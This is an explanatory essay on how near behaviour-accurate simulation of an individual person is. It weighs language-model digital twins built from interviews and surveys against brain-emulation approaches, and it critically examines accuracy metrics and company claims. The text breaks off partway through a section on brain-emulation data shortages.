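# How near behaviour-accurate simulation of a person is, and how to judge claims about it

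## What it would mean to simulate a person accurately

A behaviour-accurate simulation of a person is a computer program that says and does what that person would, even in situations it has no record of. Nobody has built one that fully meets this definition. In one relevant line of research, researchers give a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) interviews, questionnaires or letters from a single person and instruct it to respond as that person. In another, called brain emulation, they record and map a nervous system and try to run a copy of it on a computer. Forecasters predict dates for both, often under the same loose names ("digital twin", "digital copy", "upload"), but a date that makes sense for one may be badly wrong for the other.

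A simulation can convince people without accurately reproducing the person it imitates. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) distinguishes likeness to a target person from general human-likeness, which is all that a Turing test measures. In one such test, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human more than 70% of the time when it played an assigned persona, which did not have to resemble anyone in particular. *Generative Agents* (2023), which placed language-model characters in a small simulated town, likewise aimed for believable behaviour.

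A chatbot of the philosopher Daniel Dennett was built, with his permission, from his writings and the language model GPT-3. *Mimetic models*, an essay by the computer scientist Reid McIlroy-Young for the Schwartz Reisman Institute, reports a survey in which participants tried to pick Dennett's real answer from a set that included four by the model. They succeeded on average 1.2 times in five, barely better than chance, and experts on his work succeeded about half the time. So the answers sounded like Dennett, but this doesn't show that he would have given them, since a reader can miss a fake even when it contradicts what Dennett believed.

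### Simulation and emulation

Brain-emulation researchers draw their main distinction between simulation and emulation, which differ in what happens inside the program. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) takes its definitions of both from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches the outputs of its target, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing the internal causes of those outputs. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail.

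Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. But the diary holds far less information than is needed to determine the state of the writer's brain, so they argue that the model will probably fail in new circumstances. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

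This is an argument from information, and the authors report no experiment on it. It also doesn't follow from the definitions. By definition, a simulation could match a person's behaviour everywhere while working quite differently inside, and an emulation could still be a poor likeness. Zanichelli and colleagues list minimum requirements for an emulation and add that a model could meet them all and still be unfaithful. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, accordingly treats biological accuracy and behavioural accuracy as separate axes. We need evidence to determine whether a program can score high on behaviour while scoring near zero on biology.

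A faithful emulation of a particular person, with a suitable virtual body, would also be a behaviour-accurate simulation of that person. So if a person can be emulated this way by a given date, their behaviour can be simulated by then too, and possibly much earlier by a route that doesn't involve emulation. Low-fidelity emulation is a middle way in which a model learns to predict behaviour together with coarse brain recordings, without anyone mapping every neuron. Whether any of these programs would be conscious, or would be the same person as the original, is a separate question.

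### Language models, twins and connectomes

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its parameters start as random numbers. A training algorithm has the model guess the next word in a vast body of writing, compares the guess with the actual next word, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the predictions reflect a great deal about how people talk, argue and choose, although no part of the program corresponds to the neurons in anyone's head.

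A digital twin is a language model given data about one real person and told to respond as that person. Often the builders just put the data, such as an interview transcript, in the model's prompt. Neuroscientists use the same phrase for a model of the brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project to train such a model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, researchers led from the University of Warwick set a stricter condition, that a digital twin of a brain has to represent one living individual and change as new measurements of that individual arrive. A headline about a digital twin may therefore refer to a chatbot given someone's questionnaire answers or to a model of blood flow in the cortex.

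Here, the base model is the language model before it has received any information about the individual. (Engineers also use the term for a model fresh from its first stage of training.) People resemble one another, so a model with no information about someone will still be right about that person much of the time. Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested how much personal data adds to this. They built twins of about 1,800 people from each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared twins and humans on 164 new answers and behaviours. The full twins scored 0.748 on a scale of agreement with the humans, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *الذكاء الاصطناعي حاول صنع «نسخة رقمية» من الإنسان... فماذا حدث؟* reports. The model with only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, and the model with no personal data scored 0.734. Anyone who saw only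 the 0.748 would wrongly credit the 500 answers with agreement that came almost entirely from the base model.

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses through which they signal to one another. Researchers make it from dead tissue. They fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, image these under an electron microscope and trace each cell from one section to the next. They have complete maps for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and for the fruit fly, but a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. A connectome shows which neurons connect to which, but much of how each one behaves can't be determined from it, so emulation also needs recordings of activity in living neurons.

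### Tests, and how well people repeat themselves

The usual check on a digital twin is a held-out test. Researchers keep back some of a person's answers, build the twin from the rest and ask it to predict the missing ones. The withheld questions are new to the twin but similar in kind to those it has seen. Park, Zou and colleagues used this design on 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), and reran the study in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each participant had given a two-hour interview and answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The researchers withheld every answer the model had to predict and removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, where the model could have found the answers.

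An out-of-distribution test uses a situation unlike anything in the data. A hundred of someone's opinions on taxation are a fair basis for guessing the hundred-and-first, but a poor basis for guessing what she would do if she discovered that her brother had been stealing from the family firm. HugAgent, a benchmark by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, tests this kind of prediction to a small degree, with 54 participants and questions on health care, public surveillance and housing. According to Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), the best model inferred a participant's current beliefs correctly 77.56% of the time and predicted the answers to new hypothetical situations 68.61% of the time. The nine-point gap is only a rough measure of how much novelty reduces accuracy, because the two tasks may differ in other ways. The new situations were also still questions about public policy, so they were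 far less novel than discovering a brother's theft.

When HugAgent's participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, they matched their earlier answers only 85.66% of the time. This measure, called test-retest consistency, was 79.5% on the General Social Survey in the study by Park and colleagues. People's answers vary because they misread questions, hold no firm view, or change their minds, and the amount of variation depends on what is being measured. In the Park study, participants' scores on five broad personality traits barely changed over two weeks (a correlation of 0.95), but their choices in economic games for real money shifted by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random guessing would miss by 0.39.

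Researchers use retest consistency, the rate at which a person gives the same answers when asked again, as a practical ceiling on a simulation's accuracy, and many divide the accuracy by it to get a normalised accuracy. A simulation can still score above this ceiling. Suppose a woman answers a yes-or-no question "yes" nine times in ten, independently on each occasion. Two of her answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A program that also answers "yes" nine times in ten, independently of her, will match her at the same rate. A program that always answers "yes" will match her 90% of the time, so it scores higher on exact agreement even though it is a worse simulation of her, because it never gives her occasional "no".

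Brunet concludes that "the original is not exact to itself". Matching a person exactly becomes even harder over months, because the person and the program encounter different events and would diverge even if they had started out identical. Brunet compares this to meteorology, where nobody can forecast the weather on a given day next year but the climate is predictable. On this view, a good long-run simulation gives each possible response the probability it would have for the person, given the same history and circumstances. That standard seems right in principle but, as Brunet concedes, it is hard to apply because nobody can observe the other lives a person might have had. Researchers have to estimate the probabilities from a few repetitions and a model of their own, and a loose enough model would let them attribute almost any failure to chance.

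### Four targets

How near such a simulation is depends on how much of a person's behaviour it has to match. People usually have one of four targets in mind, ordered here from easiest to hardest.

At the group level the program has to get the averages of a population right, such as how much more harshly a thousand people judge a harm when they think somebody meant it. It can do this while being wrong about every person, as long as the errors cancel out. Park and colleagues ran five experiments at this level. The simulated effects rose and fell with the real ones (a correlation of 0.92), but the typical simulated effect was nearly five times too large. Park and colleagues also warn that a simulation may predict individuals well and still distort the population by making people's answers too alike. So the four levels are ordered by typical difficulty, but success at a higher level does not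 guarantee success at a lower one.

The questionnaire level concerns one person's answers to set questions, such as whether a particular retired teacher has confidence in the Supreme Court. Among the twins that Park and colleagues made without training on the survey itself, the best used both interviews and other survey answers. They chose the same option as the people they simulated 72.8% of the time. Picking the sample's most common answer to every question would have scored 59.3%.

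The everyday level is one person's free speech and choices over days. McIlroy-Young imagines a tutoring company that builds models from its tutors' e-mails, so that a tutor who is away can still "reply". The model has no list of options to choose from. It has to decide what to mention, in what tone, and whether to answer at all, and the reader may be a client who has known the tutor for years. Brunet makes the related point that a stranger, a colleague and a spouse would differ in how well they could detect an imitation, and a program could fool the stranger for a week but the spouse for only a minute. Accuracy is also harder to check at this level, because most of what a person says and does in a day goes unrecorded. McIlroy-Young's own group had earlier built models that predict the moves of individual chess players, and those predictions could be checked against a record of every move.

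At the lifelong level, the program has to match one person over years as they learn and change. Suppose a program is built from the records of a woman of thirty and then given the events of her next twenty years, including a new trade, a divorce and the death of a parent. It should then respond as she does at fifty. To do this, it needs to copy how she changes her opinions as well as the opinions she holds at thirty. Zanichelli and colleagues include this level in their scale for observable behaviour, which runs from learning over seconds to learning over days and then years. Brunet knows of no published study in which judges interacted with a copy of a person for even weeks or months.

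"A few decades away" means something different at each of these levels. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, used the phrase for human brain emulation, and put emulations of the zebrafish and fruit fly three to eight years away. At the group level, the phrase would be far too cautious for some purposes, since simulations already rank the sizes of some experimental effects. At the questionnaire level, it would mean that the 6.7-point gap between twin and retest on one well-known survey will last a generation. For everyday behaviour, two people could agree on the date and still disagree about whether the prediction had come true, because they have no common test. A lifelong simulation takes years to check after it is built. One finished in 2046 and meant to track a person for two decades could not be fully checked until 2066, unless researchers built it from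 old records and compared it with what the person had done since.

The Allen Institute's phrase, even in its intended sense, is not an estimate of when a chosen person could be copied. The first emulation of a human brain might not represent anyone in particular. In that case, it would not meet the Warwick researchers' condition of repeated measurements of one living individual.

### Where the disagreement lies

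Some people think language models with enough personal data are already close to simulating a person accurately. Schons comes close to this view, writing that models trained on extensive records of someone's writing, speech and behaviour will excel at imitating that person. Others expect brain data to make accurate simulation possible within a few decades, through emulation or something short of it. Still others think it is far off or that nobody can predict when it will come, because the measurements are out of reach or because nobody knows what the program would have to contain.

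Much of the disagreement is about how much accuracy present simulations of individuals add to what the base model gets right without data about the person, and whether more data about the same person keeps improving them. The rest is about what a simulation needs besides a record of behaviour, and whether a simulation that is accurate on familiar questions stays accurate in situations the person has never faced.

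## The case that language models and personal data will soon suffice

People who think an accurate simulation is close argue that language models have already learned from predicting text how people in general behave. On this view, the personal data only have to show which of the many people a model could imitate is the right one, and a couple of hours of talk may be enough for that.

Suppose a man tells an interviewer that he goes to Mass every Sunday and runs a small roofing firm. He hasn't mentioned abortion or business taxes, but most people would guess his views on both and expect to be right more often than not. A language model has been trained on far more text about Catholics and small businesses than any person could read, so it should guess better, and each further thing he says should narrow the possibilities.

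Joon Sung Park, the computer scientist who led the best-known test of this idea, says in Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale* that he sees an opportunity to make a first attempt at simulating societies, and that he would not have said so even five years ago. Not all supporters aim for a perfect copy of a person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a study of digital twins built from existing socio-economic survey data, treats each twin as an incomplete picture of a person and requires only that its answers be close enough to be useful. Most of the evidence that language models and personal data will soon suffice concerns this standard, which is lower than behaviour-accurate simulation.

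### The interview study

The current wave of work began in November 2024 with *Generative Agent Simulations of 1000 People*. Its main result was that simulations built from interviews reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Park and colleagues have since rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5.

A survey firm recruited American adults from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. By the firm's count, 1,458 people finished the first round in the summer of 2024, and 1,052 of them also finished the second. The first round opened with a two-hour spoken interview by an AI system, which followed a script from the American Voices Project, an existing interview study of American life. The script began by asking people to "tell me the story of your life". The researchers used a script written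 by others to avoid slanting the interview towards the questions they would later ask the model to predict.

After each reply, the language model GPT-4o either moved on to the next scripted question or asked a follow-up. If a participant said she was a dentist, the model moved on. If she mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, it might ask which trails she remembered. On average, it added 82 follow-ups to the 99 scripted questions, and the participant spoke about 6,500 words.

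The participants then filled in the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five experiments that other researchers had already published. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

The simulation is simple. The researchers put the whole transcript into the model's prompt, tell the model to answer exactly as this person would, and add up to four questions with their answer options. The model must pick an option or give a number in the allowed range. Its parameters do not change, and the next batch of questions starts from the same transcript. The 2024 version, which ran on GPT-4o, also used "expert reflections" and step-by-step reasoning, but the researchers dropped both for Opus 5.5.

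Park and colleagues identify two ways the model gets an answer from an interview transcript. Sometimes the participant has already given the answer in reply to another question. More often the model has to infer it. If a participant mentions being a full-time student, for example, the model can infer that she probably has no job and therefore no supervisor at work. In a check on 200 participants, the interview contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. The model draws these inferences using general knowledge from pretraining. For the other half of the questions, it has only looser associations to use.

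The 85% is a normalised figure, as Brunet stresses, and simulations that had only demographic facts already scored about 70% on the same scale. The 2026 version gives the raw scores:

| Measure | Demographics only | Interview | Interview and surveys | Same person after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers matched | 60.4% | 69.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Personality traits (correlation) | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
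| Economic games (average error on a 0–1 scale; lower is better) | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Experiments (median ratio of simulated to real effect; 1 is perfect) | 8.2 | 5.2 | 4.9 | – |

On the survey, using the interview and the other survey answers together closes about two-thirds of the gap between the demographic score and the person's own consistency. On personality, it closes a little less. These are real gains, and the researchers got them without training the model on anyone's answers to the questions it had to predict.

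The simulations failed on the games. No version clearly beat predicting the sample's average choice for everyone, which would miss by 0.28, and the richer data didn't help. Park and colleagues attribute this to the model's choices being closer than people's to whatever earns the most money. The experiments are harder to interpret because there were only five. In one, participants showed almost no effect, and the interview simulations correctly showed no clear effect, but the demographic simulations showed one.

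### How much of the person the base model supplies

These scores seem to support the claim that most of a simulation's accuracy comes from the model rather than from detailed personal data. With five demographic facts about a person, the model's accuracy on the survey is about three-quarters of the person's own consistency. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each interview, the score fell by only 2.3 points.

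The demographic simulation scores 60.4%, barely above the 59.3% for always picking the sample's most common answer, so a good part of what the base model seems to know about an individual is just the popular answer. The rise to 72.8% when the model gets the interview and survey answers is better evidence that it can tell one person from the rest.

It also isn't obvious that this rise needs a language model. Park and colleagues trained gradient-boosted decision trees, a conventional statistical method, on the participants' demographics and survey answers. The trees scored 72.6%, practically the same as Opus 5.5 with interviews and surveys. But they had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same question they were predicting. They can't be trained for a question nobody has asked before, because no such answers exist. A language model's pretraining seems to make up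 for the missing answers, which is a large practical benefit and roughly what supporters of the position claim.

The guess about the roofer's views on abortion can go wrong because it relies on correlations between opinions, which are rather weak in people. Across pairs of survey questions, the average strength of correlation was 0.12 among the participants, 0.36 among simulations given only demographic facts, and 0.21 even among those given interviews and surveys. The simulations make people more typical of their groups than they are. Such a model will get someone like a churchgoing roofer who supports abortion rights wrong until his view is included in its data, so the simulation depends on someone having asked him.

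### Five hundred answers from two thousand people

Park's group has not released its interviews, which contain intimate details that are hard to anonymise. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) set out to give other researchers a public dataset for the same purpose. In early 2025, they had 2,058 Americans answer 500 questions over three sittings and repeat 88 of the questions in a fourth, which took about two and a half hours in all. The questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences, and included 16 classic experiments on human judgement and a survey in which people said whether they would buy each of 40 products at a given price.

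The twins received a person's answers as text, except the answers to the experiments and the pricing survey, which they had to predict. This is somewhat harder than predicting some survey opinions from others, because the model has to use statements like "I see myself as someone who is reserved" to predict a decision about a gamble or a vaccine.

The twins scored 71.7%, against 81.7% for people repeating their own answers, which gives the normalised accuracy of about 88% that later papers quote. The scoring gives partial credit. If a person chooses 4 on a seven-point scale and the twin chooses 5, the twin is off by one of six possible steps and scores 83% on that question. Under this rule, even random guessing scored 59.2%, or 72% when normalised in the same way. Measured from random guessing instead of from zero, the twins cover 56% of the distance to the retest score. Both figures are correct,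 but 88% does not mean that the twin is right about the person nearly nine times in ten.

At the group level, the twins reproduced 8 of the 15 experimental effects that the human participants showed. In one experiment where they failed to do so, people who first see a high number give higher estimates of how many African countries belong to the United Nations than people who first see a low number. The twins showed no such effect because 98.8% of them gave the correct answer, 54. About 45% of the human participants refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but protected against a 10% risk, while only 4% of the twins refused it. In a task where about 30% of people find the best strategy, every twin found it.

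These errors matter for the argument that the base model supplies most of the person. The model can fill in missing details correctly with little personal data where it resembles people in general. But where it differs from them, its answers reflected the model's knowledge and default level of trust in doctors, even after it was given hundreds of the person's answers.

In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 12 behavioural studies from the Twin-2K-500 data. They found that twins could reproduce average effects while providing little information about which individuals differed from the average. This is possible because randomly reassigning the simulated answers among people could leave the average effect unchanged, even though no answer would then belong to the right person. The finding fits with the small gap that Peng, Brucks and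 colleagues found between twins with and without personal data. Wang's group was asking whether twins can replace some human participants in an experiment, not whether they answer accurately, but simulating a particular person requires the information about individuals that the twins provided little of.

### What companies and large projects claim

Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, who co-wrote the interview study, also co-founded Simile, the best-funded company in this field. A fourth author, the sociologist Robb Willer, holds equity in it. They disclose this in the paper, and add that they designed the study and collected the data before founding the company but revised the paper afterwards. Simile closed a $100 million funding round in February 2026, according to its lawyers at Latham & Watkins (2026). A later post by an investor at Bain Capital Ventures, *The Human Layer of AI*,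 announced more than $200 million in funding at a valuation of $2 billion.

Simile sells simulations of how customers, employees or whole populations would respond to a change. ZenML's *Building Digital Twins at Population Scale* (2026), a summary of the company's own account, says that Simile trains its models on interviews, observational data and randomised trials. It reports that the models predict people's responses 85% as accurately as people repeat their own, compared with 20–60% for the leading general-purpose models.

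The 85% is the same as the headline figure from 2024, which the founders obtained by prompting a general-purpose model, GPT-4o. In their 2026 rerun, another general-purpose model scored 87% on the normalised scale with interviews alone and 92% with surveys added, according to the table. General-purpose models may do badly when they know nothing about the person, but the founders' published results don't show them doing badly when they have the same data.

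Better evidence supports the idea that training on human behaviour helps. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model with public parameters, on other participants' interviews and answers. Its score on the survey rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, higher than Opus 5.5 scored without such training. But the training included the same questions as the test, and the researchers warn that it can make a model worse at tasks outside the training set.

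Aaru, another start-up, makes its strongest claims about elections and market research. Fortune (2026) reports that Aaru simulated the nearly two million voters in New York's mayoral primary, using data such as credit-card purchases and food-delivery orders, and came within 2,000 votes of the final count. Its co-founder Ned Koh tells potential clients "Do not trust us" and leaves them to judge the results. But an election total is a group-level result, so matching it closely is little evidence of how well the simulation predicted any one voter.

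The accounting and consulting firm EY says it used Aaru's technology to recreate its 2025 survey of wealthy investors in a day, with a median correlation of 90% between the simulated and real results. Aaru says it never saw the results beforehand, which would rule out copying. But EY was presenting its own project, so this is weaker evidence than a test by an uninvolved group. Correlation is also unaffected by constant errors. If the real shares of investors choosing four options were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and the simulation put each 15 points too high, the correlation would still be perfect. neuroflash, a competitor of Aaru, says that individual questions in the EY comparison can be out by 10 to 20 points.

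*MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes 8.3 billion "persona" records, the largest number in the field and about as many as there are people alive. A language model can act out each persona to test a website or chatbot. The researchers say they did not design the records to reconstruct identifiable people, although the project's name and the number of records suggest a simulation of humanity. They generate most of the records by drawing attributes such as age, region and education from a statistical model that keeps the combinations plausible.

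Their main behavioural test measured whether simulated users act according to their descriptions, for example whether an agent avoids risk when its description says the person does. The agents followed their descriptions in 366 of 400 trials (91.5%), as judged by another language model, but did less well when they had to operate desktop and phone applications. This supports one part of the optimists' case, since a simulation of a person is no use if the model doesn't follow its description. It doesn't show that a real person with the same description would act the same way. Li and colleagues recommend human studies before anyone applies the results to real populations.

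### The argument from model progress

Even supporters accept that present simulations fall short. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), a position paper in favour of the approach, describes five challenges, including stereotyped answers and systematic errors about particular groups, and suggests ways to work on them, such as prompting with interviews. On this view, the remaining errors are ordinary engineering problems in a quickly improving technology, and the gap between 72.8% and 79.5% on the survey looks small enough for a few more generations of models to close.

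Some evidence supports this view. Larger models simulate people better on a benchmark of 20 datasets on human behaviour, although *SimBench* describes even the best models' fidelity as "meaningful but modest". Training on behaviour can also improve simulation. Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on more than ten million choices from psychology experiments, outperformed existing cognitive models.

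The direct comparisons between models are less encouraging. The normalised score of the interview simulations rose from 85% with GPT-4o in 2024 to about 87% with Opus 5.5 in 2026, while language models improved enormously at mathematics and programming. This probably understates the progress, because the later version left out the 27 questions that overlapped with the interview, which should have been among the easiest. Toubia and colleagues tried more than a dozen combinations of model and method, and all scored between about 68% and 72%. When they replaced GPT-4.1-mini with the larger GPT-4.1 and changed nothing else, accuracy rose by about half a point in one format and three points in another. Wang and colleagues found that newer models and richer personal data improved some aspects of performance but did not reliably reduce the number of human participants that a study needs.

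General progress might make some errors worse. Developers mostly train models to give correct and sensible answers, but a good simulation of a person has to get the number of African countries wrong if that person would. Likewise, in the economic games, a model that gets better at finding the profitable move doesn't necessarily get better at predicting who will give money away. Park and colleagues suggest that models may need specific training on human behaviour. Their own attempt at this reduced many of the distortions on the survey, but it didn't reduce the overall distance from human choices in the games, where the trained model became too generous instead of too calculating.

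A fair test would keep the people, the questions and the personal data fixed and change only the model. Each new model would answer once with the personal data and once without. Researchers would then record what fraction of the gap between the score without the data and the person's own retest score closes when the data are added. Measured from the demographic simulation, that fraction is now about 65% for the survey and zero for the games. If the position is right, both figures should rise over the next few generations of models. If they don't rise while the same models keep improving at other work, that would count heavily against the claim that progress in language models will soon close the gap. The games would be especially informative because they involve actual choices with money at stake and the simulations have plenty of room to improve.

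If accuracy plateaus, supporters could still say that interviews and questionnaires were the wrong data. Park and colleagues already propose adding records of what people do, such as their everyday computer use, which other researchers have used to predict later behaviour. That reply is reasonable, but supporters who make it give up the claim that a modest amount of self-description is enough.

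## The case that brain data will deliver it within decades

If interviews and questionnaires are the wrong data, researchers could record the brain instead. Billions of neurons produce what a person says and does, and most of their activity leaves no trace in the words or actions. Suppose a woman turns down a job abroad after a week of being nearly sure she would take it. A record of her behaviour contains only the refusal. A good enough recording of her brain might also show how close she came to accepting, and a program trained on it would predict her response to the next offer better.

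Supporters of this view would use brain data in one of two ways. In low-fidelity emulation, a network learns to predict both behaviour and fairly coarse brain recordings. In structural emulation, researchers map the neurons and their connections and build a program that works in the same way. Most of the research concerns structural emulation, as does the best-known estimate of "a few decades".

### Training on behaviour and brain recordings together

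*WBE and DRL*, an essay on the website of the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, describes a middle way between copying a brain neuron by neuron and training a network from scratch. It credits the idea to a Reddit commenter called starspawn0. An image classifier normally learns only from labels, such as the word "cat" for a photograph of one. Under this proposal, volunteers look at the photographs while a scanner records their brain activity, and the training algorithm also penalises the network when its internal activity differs from theirs. If the volunteers' brains respond similarly to a cat and a fox but very differently to a teapot, the network has to learn the same similarities.

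The essay lists some two dozen studies that had tried something of this kind by 2019, using eye tracking, electrodes on the scalp (EEG) or scans of blood flow in the brain (fMRI). According to the essay, these methods were not necessarily the best at any task, but it was interesting that they worked at all. The aim was a network that imitates an average brain rather than a particular person's, as a less demanding route to capable AI than emulation.

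A later proposal on the same website, *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, extends the idea to individuals. Researchers would first train a general model on every available recording from as many brains as possible. Each part of the model would learn to predict the data from one brain region, and the parts together would have to reproduce whole-brain signals, such as EEG, and scores on personality tests. To copy a particular person, the researchers would give the model whatever general information they had about that person, then scan the most informative brain regions until the budget ran out. They would need to scan less of the person's brain if the general model were better.

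Optimists about language models make the same bet on a strong general model and a little personal data, but with interviews instead of scans. The essay argues that people have almost identical genomes and learn about the same world, so two people differ by only "a few million letters of DNA, a few megabytes of personal history". Nobody has measured the second quantity. The essay acknowledges that most datasets hold one kind of measurement per subject, so the EEG comes from one mouse and the wiring from another. It also acknowledges that some brain regions are missing from every dataset and that the method for training on whole-brain signals is still vague.

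### Neural emulators

Mitelut (2024), in *A theory of neural emulators*, gives low-fidelity emulation a formal statement. It begins by dividing the brain into parcels and measuring the activity of each one from moment to moment. A parcel could be a single neuron, a patch of tissue whose combined electrical activity reaches an electrode, or a cube in an fMRI scan. Mitelut calls the fineness of this division the granularity of the data. An emulator then consists of two functions, which it learns from simultaneous recordings of brain and behaviour:

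behaviour(t) = E( R( w(t−1), s(t−1) ) )

Here w(t−1) is the activity of all the parcels at one moment and s(t−1) is what the animal is sensing then. The function R predicts the brain's next state from these, and E predicts what the animal does from that next state. The predicted state goes back into R along with the next stimulus, so the emulator can keep running after the recording ends. Both functions can be ordinary neural networks, and nobody has to describe or understand how neurons produce behaviour.

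A language model that imitates someone from interviews can use any shortcut that gives the right answer, but an emulator must also reproduce the person's brain activity, which rules out some shortcuts and might make it more reliable in new situations. Mitelut expects accuracy to rise with the amount and detail of the data, so recordings of electrical activity should do better than fMRI, and argues that laboratories could practically collect enough data. The paper's curve of rising accuracy is a hypothesis, which Mitelut proposes to test on rodents.

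Mitelut does not expect current fMRI alone to be enough, but sees no theoretical barrier to simulating a person's behaviour accurately from it, given enough data. This seems too hopeful. If two patterns of firing lead to different choices but produce the same scan, more scans won't distinguish them unless the recordings differ at some earlier point.

The theory rests on what Mitelut calls the path-independence conjecture, which holds that behaviour and conscious states depend on the sequence of activity in the brain and not on what caused it. A surgeon's electrode can make an awake patient see images, feel an emotion or want to act, and researchers can shine light on engineered neurons to give a mouse a perception that it acts on. In each case, an outside cause produces a state that normally arises from within. If only the states matter, a program that generates the right sequence should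 produce the right behaviour, even if it calculates each state in a way that resembles nothing in the brain.

A behaviour-accurate simulation requires only the part about behaviour to be true, but the stimulation experiments support that part less than they appear to. In those experiments, the surgeon stimulates the brain, and the intact living brain produces everything that follows. An emulator must work out for itself what follows from each state, so the hard part is learning R.

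### Predicting activity in the mouse visual cortex

The best evidence that a network can learn something like R comes from mice. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) showed mice videos of natural scenes while recording neurons in the visual cortex, the part of the brain's surface that processes sight. They trained a network to predict each neuron's activity from the video and the mouse's running, pupil size and eye position. Most of the network is a shared core, which learned from more than 900 minutes of recordings of about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. For each new mouse, they left the core unchanged and fitted only the parts that account for that animal's viewpoint, state and individual neurons.

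They measured how well the model's predictions correlated with the recorded activity on stimuli kept out of training, then divided that correlation by their estimate of the best any model could reach given the noise in the recordings. This score is similar to the normalised accuracy of a digital twin. With the shared core, less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse brought the median neuron's score above 0.65 out of 1, while networks trained on one mouse alone needed more than an hour. Training on many brains and then adapting to one with a little data therefore worked, at least in this part of the mouse brain.

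The researchers then tested kinds of stimulus that were absent from all of the model's training data, including still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots and moving noise. On the striped patches, a model with the shared core passed 0.55 after 16 minutes of data from the new mouse watching natural video, while models without it again needed more than an hour. This out-of-distribution test is harder than those used on most digital twins, because drifting stripes look very little like a natural scene.

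However, the model predicts how a mouse's neurons respond when it looks at something, not what the mouse does next. It takes the mouse's running as an input rather than predicting it. In Mitelut's terms, the model learns part of R and has no E. The visual cortex is also a favourable place to start because the experimenter controls what is on the screen. A woman's decision about whether to take a job abroad depends much more on memories and plans that no experimenter controls.

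Comparable data are also hard to collect from people. Recording single neurons takes surgery, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that researchers can do this in humans only in clinical settings and only in very small volumes of tissue. For now, a low-fidelity emulation of a person would have to learn from EEG or fMRI, like the planned Stanford model. To test whether such brain data help, researchers could train one model on a person's behaviour alone and another on the same behaviour plus the brain data, then compare how well each predicts what that person does next.

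### Mapping a brain and running the map

Structural emulation has an older and more detailed plan. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) describes it as scanning a brain, decoding its circuits and generating a program whose parts correspond one-to-one to the functions of the original, then giving the program a real or virtual body. The body has to turn the program's activity into speech or movement and send back sights, sounds and hormone levels. Zanichelli and colleagues add recordings of the living brain to this plan. Researchers use some to set the model's parameters and keep others to check its predictions.

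Before building a simulation, researchers have to choose a level of detail. The simplest model neuron produces only an average firing rate. A more detailed "point neuron" adds up incoming signals and fires when the total reaches a threshold. A still more detailed model divides the cell into compartments to account for where on a branch a signal arrives, and researchers could even model single molecules. They face similar choices about synapses, which can be modelled with fixed strengths or strengths that change with use, and about chemicals such as dopamine that alter how whole circuits respond.

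The definition of emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap requires the same causal dynamics at "a chosen level" but doesn't specify which level is enough. Zanichelli and colleagues regard this as an experimental question. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, argues that any viable emulation needs at least the brain's wiring, certain cells other than neurons, modulating systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with experience. No existing model has all of these.

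Schons and Zanichelli's group describe very uneven progress across the five animals that they follow most closely:

| Animal | Neurons | Activity recorded at once | Wiring mapped | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | about half the neurons, in a worm held still | about ten complete maps | simulated worms with bodies that reproduce a few behaviours |
| Larval zebrafish | under a million | about 80% of the brain, too slowly to catch each firing | several whole-brain scans, with tracing unfinished | particular circuits, such as those for eye movements |
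| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | tens of thousands of neurons | complete maps of a female brain and a male nervous system | whole-brain models of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | up to about a million neurons | a cubic millimetre of visual cortex | patches of cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | tiny volumes, in patients | about a cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked | simplified simulations to test the hardware |

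### Why the shortage is of data

The human row of the table includes a 2024 simulation of 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, but most of its detail is guesswork. Researchers at Fudan University in China ran it on 14,000 graphics processors. According to Schons, they simulated about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of normal speed, which took about ten hours. They had no map of the wiring, so they extrapolated it from an MRI scan of one author's brain, at a resolution a million times coarser than the width of a cell. They also gave each neuron five to ten times too few synapses.

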